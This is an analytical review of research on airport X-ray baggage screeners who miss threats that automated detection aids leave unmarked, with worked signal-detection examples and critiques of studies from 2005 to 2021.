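# Omission errors in baggage screening with automated threat recognition, and what they say about radiologists using detection AI

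## How baggage is screened and how omission errors are counted

Airport security officers (screeners) search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited articles. At many airports, automated threat recognition software also analyses these images and reports possible threats, often by drawing a frame around the suspected object. The software doesn't find every threat. When it misses one and the screener does too, researchers call the screener's miss an omission error. A radiologist can make the same kind of error when detection software leaves a tumour unmarked.

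Omission errors are hard to study because people also miss threats when no software is running. A screener who clears a bag containing a bomb the software did not mark may have taken the lack of a mark to mean the bag was safe, or may have searched as carefully as ever and failed to recognise the bomb. The bag is cleared either way, but the aid caused the miss only in the first case.

### The screener's task

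Baggage screening combines visual search, which means finding an object among everything else in the bag, with a decision about whether that object is a threat. Many airports give the screener 15 seconds per image. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, used that limit in a simulated checkpoint where certified screeners clicked "OK" for a harmless bag and "NOT OK" for a suspect one. At a real checkpoint, a suspect bag goes on to a secondary search, in which another officer tests it for traces of explosive or opens it by hand. That search holds up the queue, so airports want few false alarms as well as few misses. European rules require a break of at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous screening.

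A home-made bomb has a power source, a triggering device, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them. Trained screeners can look for these parts and detect such bombs well, but they have far more trouble when the parts are hidden inside a laptop or a kettle.

### Rare threats and projected ones

Real bombs and guns almost never turn up in daily screening. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, because they become more willing to answer that nothing is there as the share of images that contain a target (the prevalence) falls.

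Many airports counter this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray system occasionally merges a recorded image of a threat into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects an object presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the object was projected. If it was, the screener inspects the image again with the projection removed. If not, the bag is searched further. Systems generally project threats onto 1 to 4% of bags. Huegli and colleagues put the resulting prevalence at about 2 to 4%, including covert tests in which auditors try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The projections give screeners regular feedback and airports a score for each employee. Under European Union rules, a screener whose hit rate on projected threats falls below a minimum must take extra training and, at many airports, pass a test before returning to X-ray screening.

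*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compares screeners' projection scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests to assess how well the scores reflect the detection of real threats. It uses four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected threats, 728 screeners and a prevalence of 2.9%. Screeners who caught more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, and the odds of passing one were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in the projection score. However, the average hit rate in covert tests was 79%, lower than the hit rate on projected threats.

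Part of the gap probably comes from projected images that are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images, and 34% were classed as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a bomb lying openly in a tray, where no attacker would put it. Errors in merging the threat into the bag image seem to matter little. A later experiment, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), estimated that removing badly aligned threats would raise the miss rate at the airport concerned only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

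In the records of Buser and colleagues, screeners failed about one covert test in five on X-ray machines without automated explosives detection, so no aid could have misled them. Any count of omission errors therefore has to allow for the many threats that professionals miss without an aid.

### What the aid marks

An explosives detection system for cabin baggage puts a frame around any region of the image whose material could be explosive. It does not mark guns or knives, which require software that recognises shapes. CASRA, a Zurich research centre to which several of these authors belong, describes such software on its research page as "becoming available". The absence of a frame from an explosives system is therefore no evidence about whether a bag contains a gun.

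The usual source for performance figures is *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018). Later papers cite it for a hit rate of 75 to 90% and a false alarm rate of 6 to 20% in systems that view the bag from several angles and meet the European Standard C2. At those rates, the systems miss 10 to 25 of every 100 bombs and mark 6 to 20 of every 100 harmless bags. The figures describe equipment from 2018 or earlier. A 2022 paper by Huegli and colleagues also cites a 2015 publication for them, and papers as late as 2025 repeat them unchanged. Newer scanners use computed tomography, which produces a three-dimensional image. In February 2020, airports and manufacturers told Huegli's team that these scanners could soon bring false alarms below 5%, but personal communication is weak evidence for a performance figure.

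Manufacturers choose how much evidence the software needs before it raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold increases both the system's hit rate and its false alarm rate. For bombs, they usually set it low.

*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways airports can handle alarms. With on-screen alarm resolution, the screener looks at the marked image and decides whether the alarm is true. With an automated decision, every bag that raises an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever the screener thinks. Some countries keep on-screen resolution because searching every marked bag by hand would slow the checkpoint. The choice matters for marked bombs, which a screener can mistakenly clear under on-screen resolution, but not for unmarked bombs, which only the screener can detect at that stage under either rule.

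Schwaninger co-authored every study of working screeners named so far. This makes the methods easy to compare, but the findings depend heavily on a single research group.

### The terms

Answering "NOT OK" to an image with a threat is a hit, and answering "OK" to one is a miss. Answering "NOT OK" to a harmless image is a false alarm. The same terms apply to the aid, which marks images with a frame instead of answering, so a paper may report one hit rate for the software alone and another for the screener working with it. The aid's response and the screener's answer combine into the following cases.

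| The aid | Threat in the bag? | Screener answers "NOT OK" | Screener answers "OK" |
|---|---|---|---|
| frames the threat | yes | hit | miss of a marked threat |
| frames a harmless object while the threat lies elsewhere (miscue) | yes | hit, if the screener has found the real threat | miss after a miscue |
| frames a harmless object | no | false alarm | correct clearance |
| silent | yes | hit without help | omission error |
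| silent | no | false alarm | correct clearance |

Miscues get their own row because the aid does mark something, but its frame draws attention to the wrong place. For example, an explosives detection system might frame a block of cheese in a bag with a knife at the other end. The 2022 experiment counted any "NOT OK" answer to an image with a threat as a hit, so a screener who stopped a bag over a harmless charger and never saw the bomb scored the same as one who found it. This rule can undercount omission errors. In the 2025 experiment, screeners had to click on the object they suspected, and only a correct location counted.

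Compliance is the share of "NOT OK" answers among images on which the aid raised an alarm, whether the alarm was true or false. Compliance falls when people have seen many false alarms and start to ignore true ones, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Reliance is the share of "OK" answers among images on which the aid raised no alarm. These include images with and without a threat, unless the researchers separate them. Among those with a threat, reliance equals the rate of omission errors.

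The word "reliance" can mislead here. A screener who had covered the frames with tape would still clear some bags with unmarked bombs, and the formula would count each of them as reliance. In their verbal definition, Huegli and colleagues attribute omission errors to operators showing "too much reliance" on the aid and monitoring it inadequately. The count of missed bombs doesn't identify a cause, and it could be high even if screeners paid the aid no attention.

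Two further measures come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty. They use H, the hit rate, and FA, the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells threats from harmless objects. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person requires before answering "NOT OK", so a person with a higher c is more reluctant to stop a bag.

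Suppose a screener catches 80% of threats and stops 10% of harmless bags, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. Suppose also that, on bags the aid has not flagged, the same screener catches only 68% of threats but stops only 5% of harmless bags. Misses rise from 20 to 32 in every 100 threats, but d′ is almost unchanged at 2.11, while c rises to 0.59. By this measure, the screener distinguishes threats from harmless bags as well as before, but wants more evidence before stopping a bag the aid has not flagged. This is reasonable when threats are so rare that an unflagged bag is nearly always harmless. If the screener instead searched less of the bag because the aid had not flagged it, d′ would fall.

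Unfortunately d′ is a shaky instrument for X-ray images. It assumes that threat images and harmless images vary equally in how suspicious they look. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, concluded that d′ is not a valid measure for this task and advised researchers to report a second one beside it, d_a with a slope s of 0.5:

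d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(FA)]

A slope of 0.5 means assuming that threat images vary twice as much as harmless ones. For the invented screener, d_a falls from 1.88 to 1.63. The same answers therefore look like pure caution on one measure and partly reduced sensitivity on the other, so it is worth checking which measure researchers used when they claim that an aid left people's sensitivity unchanged. Both measures also need a false alarm rate, which airport records often lack. Buser and colleagues could not calculate one because their system stored only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for oversized liquids or electronics left inside.

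### Omission rate and excess misses

Discussions of omission errors often use the same name for two quantities. The omission rate is the share of threats the aid did not mark that people miss when working with it. The excess misses are that rate minus the miss rate on the same threats when people work without the aid, and only this difference measures harm done by the aid.

In a hypothetical test, the aid leaves 25 bombs unmarked. Screeners miss 10 of them when working without the aid and 15 when working with it. The omission rate is 15 out of 25, or 60%, but the unaided miss rate on the same bombs is 40%. The excess is therefore 20 percentage points, which means the aid accounts for five of the 15 misses. That is a net figure, because the aid may have led screeners to miss seven bombs they would otherwise have found and freed enough of their time to find two others. The excess can even be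 negative if the aid's marks save screeners so much effort on marked bags that they search the rest better.

The extra misses on unmarked bombs are also only part of the aid's effect. Suppose the 25 unmarked bombs belong to a set of 100, and the aid marks the other 75.

| Bombs | Number | Missed without the aid | Missed with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 75 | 15 | 6 |
| Unmarked | 25 | 10 | 15 |
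| All | 100 | 25 | 21 |

The aid saves nine bombs and costs five. An airport would be right to use it, and right to worry about the five.

The invented set also shows why aided and unaided screeners need to be compared on the same bombs. People working alone miss 25% of all 100 bombs but 40% of the ones the aid leaves unmarked, because in this example the software tends to miss bombs that people also find hard. A researcher who compared the 60% omission rate with the overall unaided rate of 25% would report an excess of 35 points, 15 of which come only from the difficulty of the bombs. Comparing marked with unmarked bombs within the aided group is worse, because that 52-point gap (8% against 60%) mixes the help people got from the frames with the difficulty of the bombs and any harm caused by the absence of a frame.

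Some threats are much harder to find than others. For the 600 images in their 2025 experiment, Riz à Porta and colleagues used airport records to calculate how often screeners had missed each projected threat across all the bags it had appeared in. The mean miss rate was 9%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so a minority of the threats must account for a large part of the misses. A threat's angle, the objects that overlap it and the clutter in the bag all affect how hard it is to find.

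Software and people may not miss the same bombs. Dense objects in front of a charge could plausibly hide it from both. But people recognise a bomb largely by its wires and detonator, while the software responds to the explosive material, so the software could miss a bomb with a small charge and obvious wiring that a person would easily spot. In the experiments by Huegli's team, image experts placed the frames by hand, so their choices determined which bombs went unmarked. Those bombs could be harder or easier to spot than the rest, by design or by accident. The safest design gives one group the aid and another group the same images without it, then reports each group's misses on the bombs left unmarked for the aided group. Varying which bombs go unmarked from one participant to the next is better still, because each bomb then appears both marked and unmarked.

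The other difficulty is small samples. A test of 400 images at a prevalence of 3% contains 12 threats, and an aid with a hit rate of 75% leaves three of them unmarked, too few to estimate the omission rate reliably. Experimenters therefore use far more threats than an airport would see, which probably makes their participants more alert to threats than screeners on shift. Even then, chance could easily explain a large difference between small samples. If one screener misses 10 of 25 unmarked bombs without the aid and another misses 15 of 25 with it, the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 14 points.

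## Students and certified screeners looking for guns and knives with a cue (2005 to 2020)

Most of the early experiments on aided baggage screening used students instead of airport staff, and guns or knives instead of bombs. Students are easy to recruit, and they can recognise a pistol or a knife in an X-ray image without training. The researchers mainly wanted to know which kind of cue helps people most, but they also built errors into their aids, so the experiments give some evidence of what people do when the software is wrong. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the standard measures mix the aid's influence with the person's own skill.

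### A mark on the object or a signal for the whole bag

*Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task on Reliance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois (Goh, 2005), compared direct cues, which mark the suspected object, with indirect cues, which signal that the bag as a whole is suspect and leave the searching to the person. The direct cue was a green circle around a possible target, and the indirect cue was a green border around the entire image. Each had a more reliable and a less reliable version. Participants screened luggage images in two sessions, first with the aid and then without it, while a control group worked unaided both times.

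The circle saves people from searching the whole image, but Goh pointed out that it can also cause attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on the marked area and neglects the rest. Only direct cues can produce a miscue, which draws attention to the wrong part of the bag. A border around the image may also be incorrect, but it doesn't mark a location within the bag.

The circle worked better overall. Participants came closer to making the best possible use of it, and they gained more from the reliable circle than from the unreliable one. With the border, higher reliability made little difference. A plausible reason is that a border prompts people to look harder without showing them where, so a hard search stays hard however reliable the signal is. Goh also recorded eye movements and found that people with the circle spent longer looking at the target.

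In the second session, without the aid, people who had used it outperformed the control group, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained most. Goh suggested that the extra time spent looking at targets had taught them what targets look like. Such learning can inflate the count of excess misses in experiments that test the same people first with an aid and then without it. Suppose people who have never used the aid miss 40% of a set of threats, but miss 35% unaided after practising with it. If they missed 45% while using it, the apparent excess would be ten points and the true one five. Experimenters can avoid this error by using separate groups or by varying the order of the conditions.

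Goh also wrote a conference paper with Douglas Wiegmann, who supervised the thesis, and Poornima Madhavan, on direct and indirect cues when the automation fails. Later researchers took their types of cue from it. *Age and automation interact to influence performance* (Wiegmann, McCarley and colleagues, 2006) made a similar comparison between a cue to the location of a possible threat and a text message advising the person to stop or pass the bag. According to Liechty (2019, *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*), people with an aid distinguished threats from harmless bags better than people without one, and the location cue helped more than the message. However, the message appeared only after the X-ray image had vanished, so participants could not recheck the image. Part of the location cue's advantage may therefore come from its timing.

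*Effects of Age on Utilization and Perceived Reliability*, a 2003 conference paper, describes an earlier age effect in a study of 45 young and 45 elderly adults, some of whom had an aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 25%. The aid improved sensitivity only among the young. Both age groups thought it equally reliable, so the older participants seem to have made less use of it. Underusing an aid loses the help that correct alarms give, but it should also limit the omission errors the aid causes, since people who pay it little attention are unlikely to be misled when it gives no alarm.

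*Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018) was the largest of these comparisons, with 140 participants. Twenty worked without an aid. The others had an aid of low or high reliability that offered direct cues, indirect cues, or a free choice between direct cues, indirect cues and none. Direct cues gave a clear advantage in detection and speed. Free choice brought no benefit, because people mostly stayed with the setting they preferred. Higher reliability improved performance and raised trust.

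Experiments in Illinois and Switzerland therefore both found that marking the object helps more than giving a signal for the whole bag. But those averages combine correct and incorrect marks, so marks could work better overall and still substantially hurt performance on bags where they point to the wrong place.

### Circles that missed the knife

Liechty's thesis at Old Dominion University comes closer to isolating that damage. Its 60 participants, 30 in each of two experiments, looked for one particular military-style knife. Each image appeared for between 0.25 and 3 seconds, and the participant then chose to stop or pass the bag. Everyone completed three blocks of 200 images, half of which contained the knife. One block was unaided. In another, a yellow circle showed where a knife was most likely to be. In the third, a coloured frame around the whole image recommended stopping the bag (red)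 or passing it (green).

The circle appeared on every bag, whether or not the bag held a knife, so it showed where a knife might be but not whether there was one. In the first experiment the aids were right 90% of the time, so 10 of the 100 knives were outside the circle. In the second they were right 60% of the time, so 40 knives were outside it. Participants knew in advance how accurate the aids were.

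At 90% reliability both aids improved sensitivity. Liechty estimated that with unlimited viewing time d′ would reach 2.39 without an aid, 2.62 with the coloured frame and 2.98 with the circle. The circle's advantage over unaided work was fairly well supported, but its advantage over the frame was not. At 60% reliability neither aid helped, and the data favoured a model with no difference between the three conditions by about twelve to one.

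Liechty considered two explanations for the second result. Participants who knew that the aid was wrong four times in ten may have ignored it. Or the circle may have made the 60 knives inside it easier to find and the 40 outside it harder, with the two effects cancelling out. In support of the second explanation, Liechty cited experiments by the psychologist Michael Posner, in which people detected a target less accurately when a cue had first drawn their attention elsewhere.

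Liechty reported one sensitivity score for each condition, so the thesis does not show whether people ignored the circle or whether it helped them find knives inside it and made them miss knives outside it. In an invented example, people find 80% of the knives without an aid and 90% of those inside a circle. If they still find 80% overall, they must find only 65% of the knives outside the circle, which means the miscues make them miss an extra 15 percentage points. People who ignored the circle would also score 80% overall. Even separate scores from the first experiment would not have settled the question, because each person saw only two miscued knives at each of the five viewing times.

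Liechty had expected the coloured frame to do more harm than the circle when reliability fell. This expectation came from the lumberjack hypothesis (taller trees fall harder), which holds that the more of a task an aid takes over, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it fails. The frame takes over more of the task than the circle because it can recommend passing the bag. But sensitivity dropped more between the two experiments with the circle than with the frame. Liechty's explanation was that participants could still see the X-ray image and check a green frame against it. Screeners at a checkpoint can also check a recommendation against the image.

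People also appear to have gained less from the aids than they could have. The 90% aid had a d′ of 2.56 by itself, so participants with the coloured frame, at 2.62, did hardly better than if they had always followed it. If the person and the aid make independent errors, signal detection theory puts the upper limit for the pair at the square root of the sum of their squared sensitivities, about 3.5 here. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicates this shortfall with a 93% reliable aid, also in a search for knives.

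Participants in these knife experiments were mostly students, and in Liechty's they had at most three seconds and a single target to remember. Professional screeners have more time, many more kinds of threat to look for, and months or years of practice.

### Certified screeners with an aid they could switch off

Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, gave the same task to 30 certified screeners and 31 students, half of each with an aid and half without. They excluded one student for very poor results, which left 15 people in each of the four groups. The screeners had about 16 months of experience on average, and none had more than three years. In a pre-test without any aid, they were far better than the students (d′ of 2.60 against 1.63). Among both screeners and students, those about to receive the aid did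 no better on the pre-test than those who would work without it.

The main test consisted of 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Participants had up to 20 seconds per image. To stop a bag, they first had to click on the object they suspected.

The aid had three settings, and participants could change between them at any time:

- no support, which was the setting at the start
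- a red frame around the whole bag, with the word "Target" above it
- a red frame around the suspected object

In the two settings with the aid, it displayed "No target" whenever it found nothing. It was right on 75% of images. Its errors were false alarms on harmless bags and miscues on bags with a threat. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners, no aid | Screeners, aid | Students, no aid | Students, aid |
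|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Threats located correctly | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Hit rate (from d′ and c) | 76% | 84% | 48% | 67% |
| False alarm rate (from d′ and c) | 6% | 9% | 11% | 15% |

The last two rows are not in the paper. They come from reversing the formulas for d′ and c, and they are approximate because the calculation starts from group averages.

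The paper's main result is that students became clearly more sensitive with the aid and screeners did not. But the test of whether the aid helped students more than screeners just missed the usual significance threshold for sensitivity (p = 0.060), although it passed for locating the threat (p = 0.009). Three of the 15 screeners in the aided group never switched the aid on, which dilutes any effect it had on the others. The screeners were also 46 years old on average and the students 26. Only younger adults gained from an aid in the 2003 study, so some of the difference credited to expertise may come from age, although 46 is far from elderly.

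The aid did have some effect on the screeners. Their criterion fell from 0.43 to 0.17, so they stopped bags more readily. (According to a sentence in the paper's discussion, people answered "threat" less often with the aid, but the criteria indicate the opposite.) By the reconstructed rates, screeners with the aid missed 16 of every 100 guns and knives instead of 24, and stopped nine of every 100 harmless bags instead of six. These changes cancel out on d′, but on d_a, the alternative measure, the screeners improved from about 1.90 to 2.10 and the students from about 0.69 to 1.22. An airport might well accept three extra searches per 100 harmless bags in return for eight fewer missed weapons per 100, but real weapons are so rare that, on an ordinary day, each additional weapon found would require far more extra searches.

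Unaided screeners stopped about 76% of the bags with a threat and clicked on the threat in 74%, so they rarely stopped a bag for the wrong object. Aided screeners stopped 84% and clicked on the threat in 78%. Among students the gap also widened with the aid, from about six points to ten. One explanation is that some people accepted a frame on a harmless object (a miscue) and stopped a bag whose real weapon they had not seen. If miscues caused all the extra cases, this happened in roughly one miscued bag in six. An officer might still find the weapon in secondary search. But the estimate depends on small differences between averages, and the paper does not report results for miscued bags separately. Huegli and colleagues later did so with professional screeners and bombs.

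### Why the screeners seemed to follow the aid more

Chavaillaz and colleagues found that screeners followed the aid more than students did. They had expected the opposite, because students had less skill of their own to fall back on. Compliance with alarms was 76% among screeners and 58% among students, and reliance on the "No target" message was 96% among screeners and 88% among students. Yet the two groups' trust ratings for the aid, 4.27 and 3.95 on a seven-point scale, did not differ significantly.

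The screeners' compliance almost matched the aid's 75% reliability, and their reliance came close to the 100% accuracy of its "No target" messages. The paper concluded that experienced people can judge how good an aid is and follow it accordingly. It also proposed that screeners use an aid to confirm decisions they have already reached, while students use it to reach decisions. Students who trusted the aid more also complied with it more. There was no such link among screeners, but only 12 were left in that analysis.

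A simpler explanation for the difference in compliance and reliance is that the screeners were better at finding guns and knives. Suppose there were 200 images, 100 with a threat. If the aid's errors were split evenly between false alarms and miscues, as the design suggests, it framed the right object in 75 of the threat images and a harmless object in the other 25. It also raised false alarms on 25 of the harmless images and reported no target on the remaining 75. Of its 125 alarms, 100 were therefore on bags that contained a threat. A screener who never made a mistake and never looked at the aid would answer "NOT OK" to 80% of the images with an alarm and "OK" to 100% of those without one, and would appear to be following the aid closely.

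The unaided groups show how real people perform without an aid. Applying their reconstructed hit and false alarm rates to the same mix of images gives a baseline for each measure.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, measured with the aid | 76% | 58% |
| Expected on the same images with no aid | 62% | 41% |
| Reliance, measured with the aid | 96% | 88% |
| Expected on the same images with no aid | 94% | 89% |

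The baseline is rough because it treats the images in each category as equally difficult. The measured figures for screeners also leave out the three who never used the aid. Still, the gap between screeners and students is about as large in the expected figures as in the measured ones. Alarms raised the share of "NOT OK" answers by about 14 points among screeners and 17 among students, which gives no reason to think that screeners followed alarms more. The "No target" messages barely changed either group's answers. The paper's evidence for a special skill in judging the aid is therefore weak. The idea that screeners use an aid to confirm their decisions remains a guess, which the paper suggests testing with interviews or questionnaires.

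The reliance figures have another limit, which matters more for omission errors. The aid raised an alarm on every bag that held a gun or a knife, even if it framed the wrong object, so every bag without an alarm was harmless and "OK" was always the correct answer. The 96% is therefore a rate of correct clearances, and when students stopped 12% of these bags, every stop was a false alarm. Nobody in this experiment could commit an omission error. High reliance here was good performance, and it doesn't show whether the same screeners would have noticed a gun that the aid had missed. Chavaillaz and colleagues left this question for future work.

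### An aid that did miss guns and knives

The same group's later paper, *Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020), mainly examined which false alarms people believe, but its aid also left some threats unmarked. In the experiment, 120 psychology students looked for guns and knives in 256 images, half of which contained a target. The aid either framed the suspected object or displayed "No target" in green. It was correct on about 72% of images for half of the students and about 91% for the rest, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. This works out to 36 of the 128 threats left unmarked by the weaker aid and 12 by the stronger one.

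Students with the stronger aid answered "OK" to 85% of the images on which it reported no target, against 77% for students with the weaker aid. The researchers interpreted this as greater reliance on the more reliable system, in line with earlier work. But a difference in that direction would have appeared even if no student had paid attention to the aid's messages, because 28% of the images on which the weaker aid reported no target contained a weapon, compared with 9% for the stronger aid. Someone who ignored the aid and judged every bag correctly would have answered "OK" to 72% of these images with the weaker aid and 91% with the stronger one.

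The students with the weaker aid cleared 77% of the images it left unmarked, but only 72% of those images were harmless, so they must have cleared some bags with weapons in them. Even if they never stopped a harmless unmarked bag, they missed at least 18% of the unmarked threats. If they wrongly stopped 10% of the harmless unmarked bags, which is plausible for students, the omission rate rises to 43%.

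For the stronger aid, the calculation gives almost no information about how often students missed unmarked threats. A false alarm rate of 6% on the silent images implies that they missed 3% of these threats, and a rate of 10% implies 41%. The silent images contained so few threats that a small change in the false alarm rate greatly changes the estimate.

Some of the students had also read an explanation of why the aid might fail. It made them slower to answer when a threat was present but did not change their reliance on the aid. This is not very surprising, because the explanation was about harmless objects that the software mistakes for weapons, which gave the students little reason to doubt a "No target" message. The result leaves open whether a warning about missed threats would work better.

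All 120 students used an aid in the main test. They had worked without one only in the pre-test, which used different images that disappeared after four seconds. So even a precise omission rate could not have shown how many more misses they made with the aid than they would have made without it.

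## How much of the bag people search when the aid reports no threat (2021)

Most of the experiments with guns and knives could not count the extra misses an aid causes. Another approach is to measure how much of each bag people inspect, because someone who looks at less of a bag after the aid reports no threat is more likely to miss whatever the aid overlooked. Researchers can measure this on harmless bags too, so they don't need the aid to fail often.

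### Searching through a small window

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 novices look for guns and knives in greyscale X-ray images. Each image appeared in full for a fifth of a second and then turned grey. After that, participants could see only the part inside a rectangle covering about 6% of the image, which they moved with the mouse. The software recorded the share of the image that each person uncovered before answering.

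One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. If time ran out, the bag counted as cleared. Screeners often take only about six seconds, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review of eye-movement research by Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues.

Each participant screened 120 bags with an aid and 120 without, in an order that varied between participants. Before each image appeared, the aid showed a green circle if it had detected no threat in the bag or a red one if it had. A frame in the same colour and a short text stayed on the screen during the search. Each block of 60 bags included 30 with a threat. The aid raised eight false alarms and missed one threat per block, so it was correct on 85% of bags. Participants knew it could make both kinds of error.

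The green signal was more reliable than the red one. In each block, 22 of the 23 green signals were correct (96%), compared with 29 of the 37 red ones (78%), so a person who saw green had good reason to expect a harmless bag.

### When a search stops

Rieger and colleagues took their predictions from the self-terminating model of visual search, in which a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. If a bag holds N objects, each equally likely to be the target, the person finds it after (N + 1)/2 inspections on average, but has to inspect all N to be sure there is none. With 20 objects, that means 10.5 inspections on average for a bag with a threat and 20 for a harmless one.

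People often stop searching before they have inspected everything, so models of search include a quitting threshold, the point at which a person who has found nothing stops. A green signal could lower this threshold. A red signal for the whole bag shouldn't help people find the threat much faster. Rieger and colleagues therefore expected the aid to shorten searches of harmless bags but have little effect on searches of bags with a threat.

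Research on rare targets supports the same prediction. Donnelly and colleagues report that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects, take longer to reach the target and are less likely to recognise it when they do. Half the bags in this experiment contained a threat, but only one in 23 bags with a green signal did, so a participant who took the signal into account was in effect searching for a rare target.

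### Four points less

The aid made people slightly less accurate overall. The two middle rows of the table are not in the paper, but they follow from its averages.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Threats caught | about 90% | about 90% |
| Harmless bags stopped | about 13% | about 17% |
| Criterion (c) | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Extra share of the image uncovered in harmless bags, compared with bags holding a threat | 22.0 points | 18.0 points |

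The loss of accuracy therefore came from false alarms. People stopped about four more of every 100 harmless bags and caught no more threats, which fits the fall in the criterion. Sensitivity, measured as d_a, did not change reliably. Rieger and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that people working alone were already more accurate than the aid. That explanation fits the group with 5 seconds per bag less well. Its average d_a was 1.96, and the aid alone would have scored 2.59, so these participants could have gained from the aid but still did not clearly benefit.

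On average, participants uncovered 47% of the image when the bag was harmless and 27% when it held a threat, as one would expect if people stop searching once they find the target. The absolute figures mean little because the bags did not fill the whole display. The difference was 22 points without the aid and 18 with it. Rieger and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to harmless bags, on which participants stopped earlier and uncovered less when they had the aid. If coverage of bags with a threat stayed the same, coverage of harmless bags fell from about 49% to 45% of the image.

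That average covers harmless bags with either signal, because the paper does not separate them. If people searched the falsely red bags as thoroughly as they did without the aid, the whole reduction came from the green bags and was about 5.5 points for those bags.

Other details suggest a smaller effect. A person who believes a false alarm may also stop early, but not because of reassurance. If searches with the additional false alarms ended after 27% of the image instead of 49%, they would explain almost one of the four points. They can't explain the whole difference, because response times show the same pattern and Rieger and colleagues calculated those from correct answers only. Without the aid, people took 2.8 seconds longer over harmless bags than over bags with a threat, and with it they took 2.3 seconds longer.

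One participant uncovered nothing in any harmless bag while using the aid. This lowered the average by about a point if that person searched as much as the others when working alone. The typical participant's search probably became only a little shorter.

Even a small reduction could matter when the aid misses a threat, because a bag with an unmarked gun looks harmless until the person sees the gun. If threats were spread evenly over the area that people uncover when working alone, and people uncovered 5.5 points less on green bags, they would fail to uncover about 11 of every 100 threats that they would have uncovered alone. The real figure is probably lower, because people look first where they expect to find something.

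The experiment offers some evidence of this habit. Rieger and colleagues placed 70% of the threats in the same quarter of the image, and participants found those threats after uncovering less of the image. Participants with 10 seconds caught threats elsewhere just as often, but those with 5 seconds caught them 4.8 percentage points less often. People who run out of time therefore seem to skip the places where threats are unlikely. People who stop early because of a green signal might do the same, although the aid did not reliably change the effect of location in this experiment.

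### Two missed threats per person

None of this shows that the aid caused more omission errors. Each participant saw only two threats that the aid had missed, and Rieger and colleagues did not analyse them separately. The overall miss rate can't show it either. With the aid, the average participant missed about six of 60 threats, at least four of which the aid had correctly reported. A participant who missed both unreported threats because of the aid, plus four others, would have the same total as one who missed six without being influenced by it.

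Because the aid rarely missed a threat, any harm from its misses would also have little effect on the total. If a green signal made people miss ten more of every 100 unreported threats, and the aid failed to report one threat in 30, people would miss about three more of every 1,000 threats overall. An experiment with 45 people could not detect that. With an explosives detection system that misses 10 to 25% of bombs, the same effect would mean 10 to 25 extra misses per 1,000 bombs.

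Across all participants, the aid missed 90 threats. Rieger and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could compare participants' miss rate on these 90 with their rate on similar images in the unaided half. The sample is large enough to reveal a big excess but not a small one. The aid's misses always came at position 56 or 58 in a block of 60, because Rieger and colleagues wanted people to build up trust in the aid before it failed. Participants may also have been tired by then, so a fair comparison would use unaided images from the end of a block.

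The green signal was also unusually informative, lowering the chance of a threat from one in two to one in 23. At a checkpoint where 3% of bags contain a bomb, real or projected, an explosives system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 10% would leave a bomb in about one in 117 of the bags it did not flag, compared with one in 33 of all bags. The absence of an alarm would therefore cut the odds of a bomb by a factor of less than four, whereas the green signal in the experiment cut the odds of a threat by a factor of 22. Screeners at the checkpoint have less reason to change how they search when there is no alarm, although they may already be searching less because threats are rare.

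Another difference is that moving a small mouse-controlled window over a grey image takes more effort than moving the eyes. This could make people stop searching sooner, so the size of the effect may not carry over to free viewing. The window also removes peripheral vision, but Rieger and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because people find it hard to identify objects at the edge of their sight.

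The aid gave no location either, so this experiment can't show whether a frame on the wrong object ends a search early.

### Where people look when they hurry

Time pressure also shortened searches, and its effect on misses was large enough to measure. Participants with 5 seconds per bag missed about nine more of every 100 threats than those with 10 seconds. They moved the window faster, but on harmless bags they still covered less of the image. They showed no sign of depending more on the aid, unlike participants in several earlier laboratory studies. Rieger and colleagues suggest that those studies put people under much stronger time pressure.

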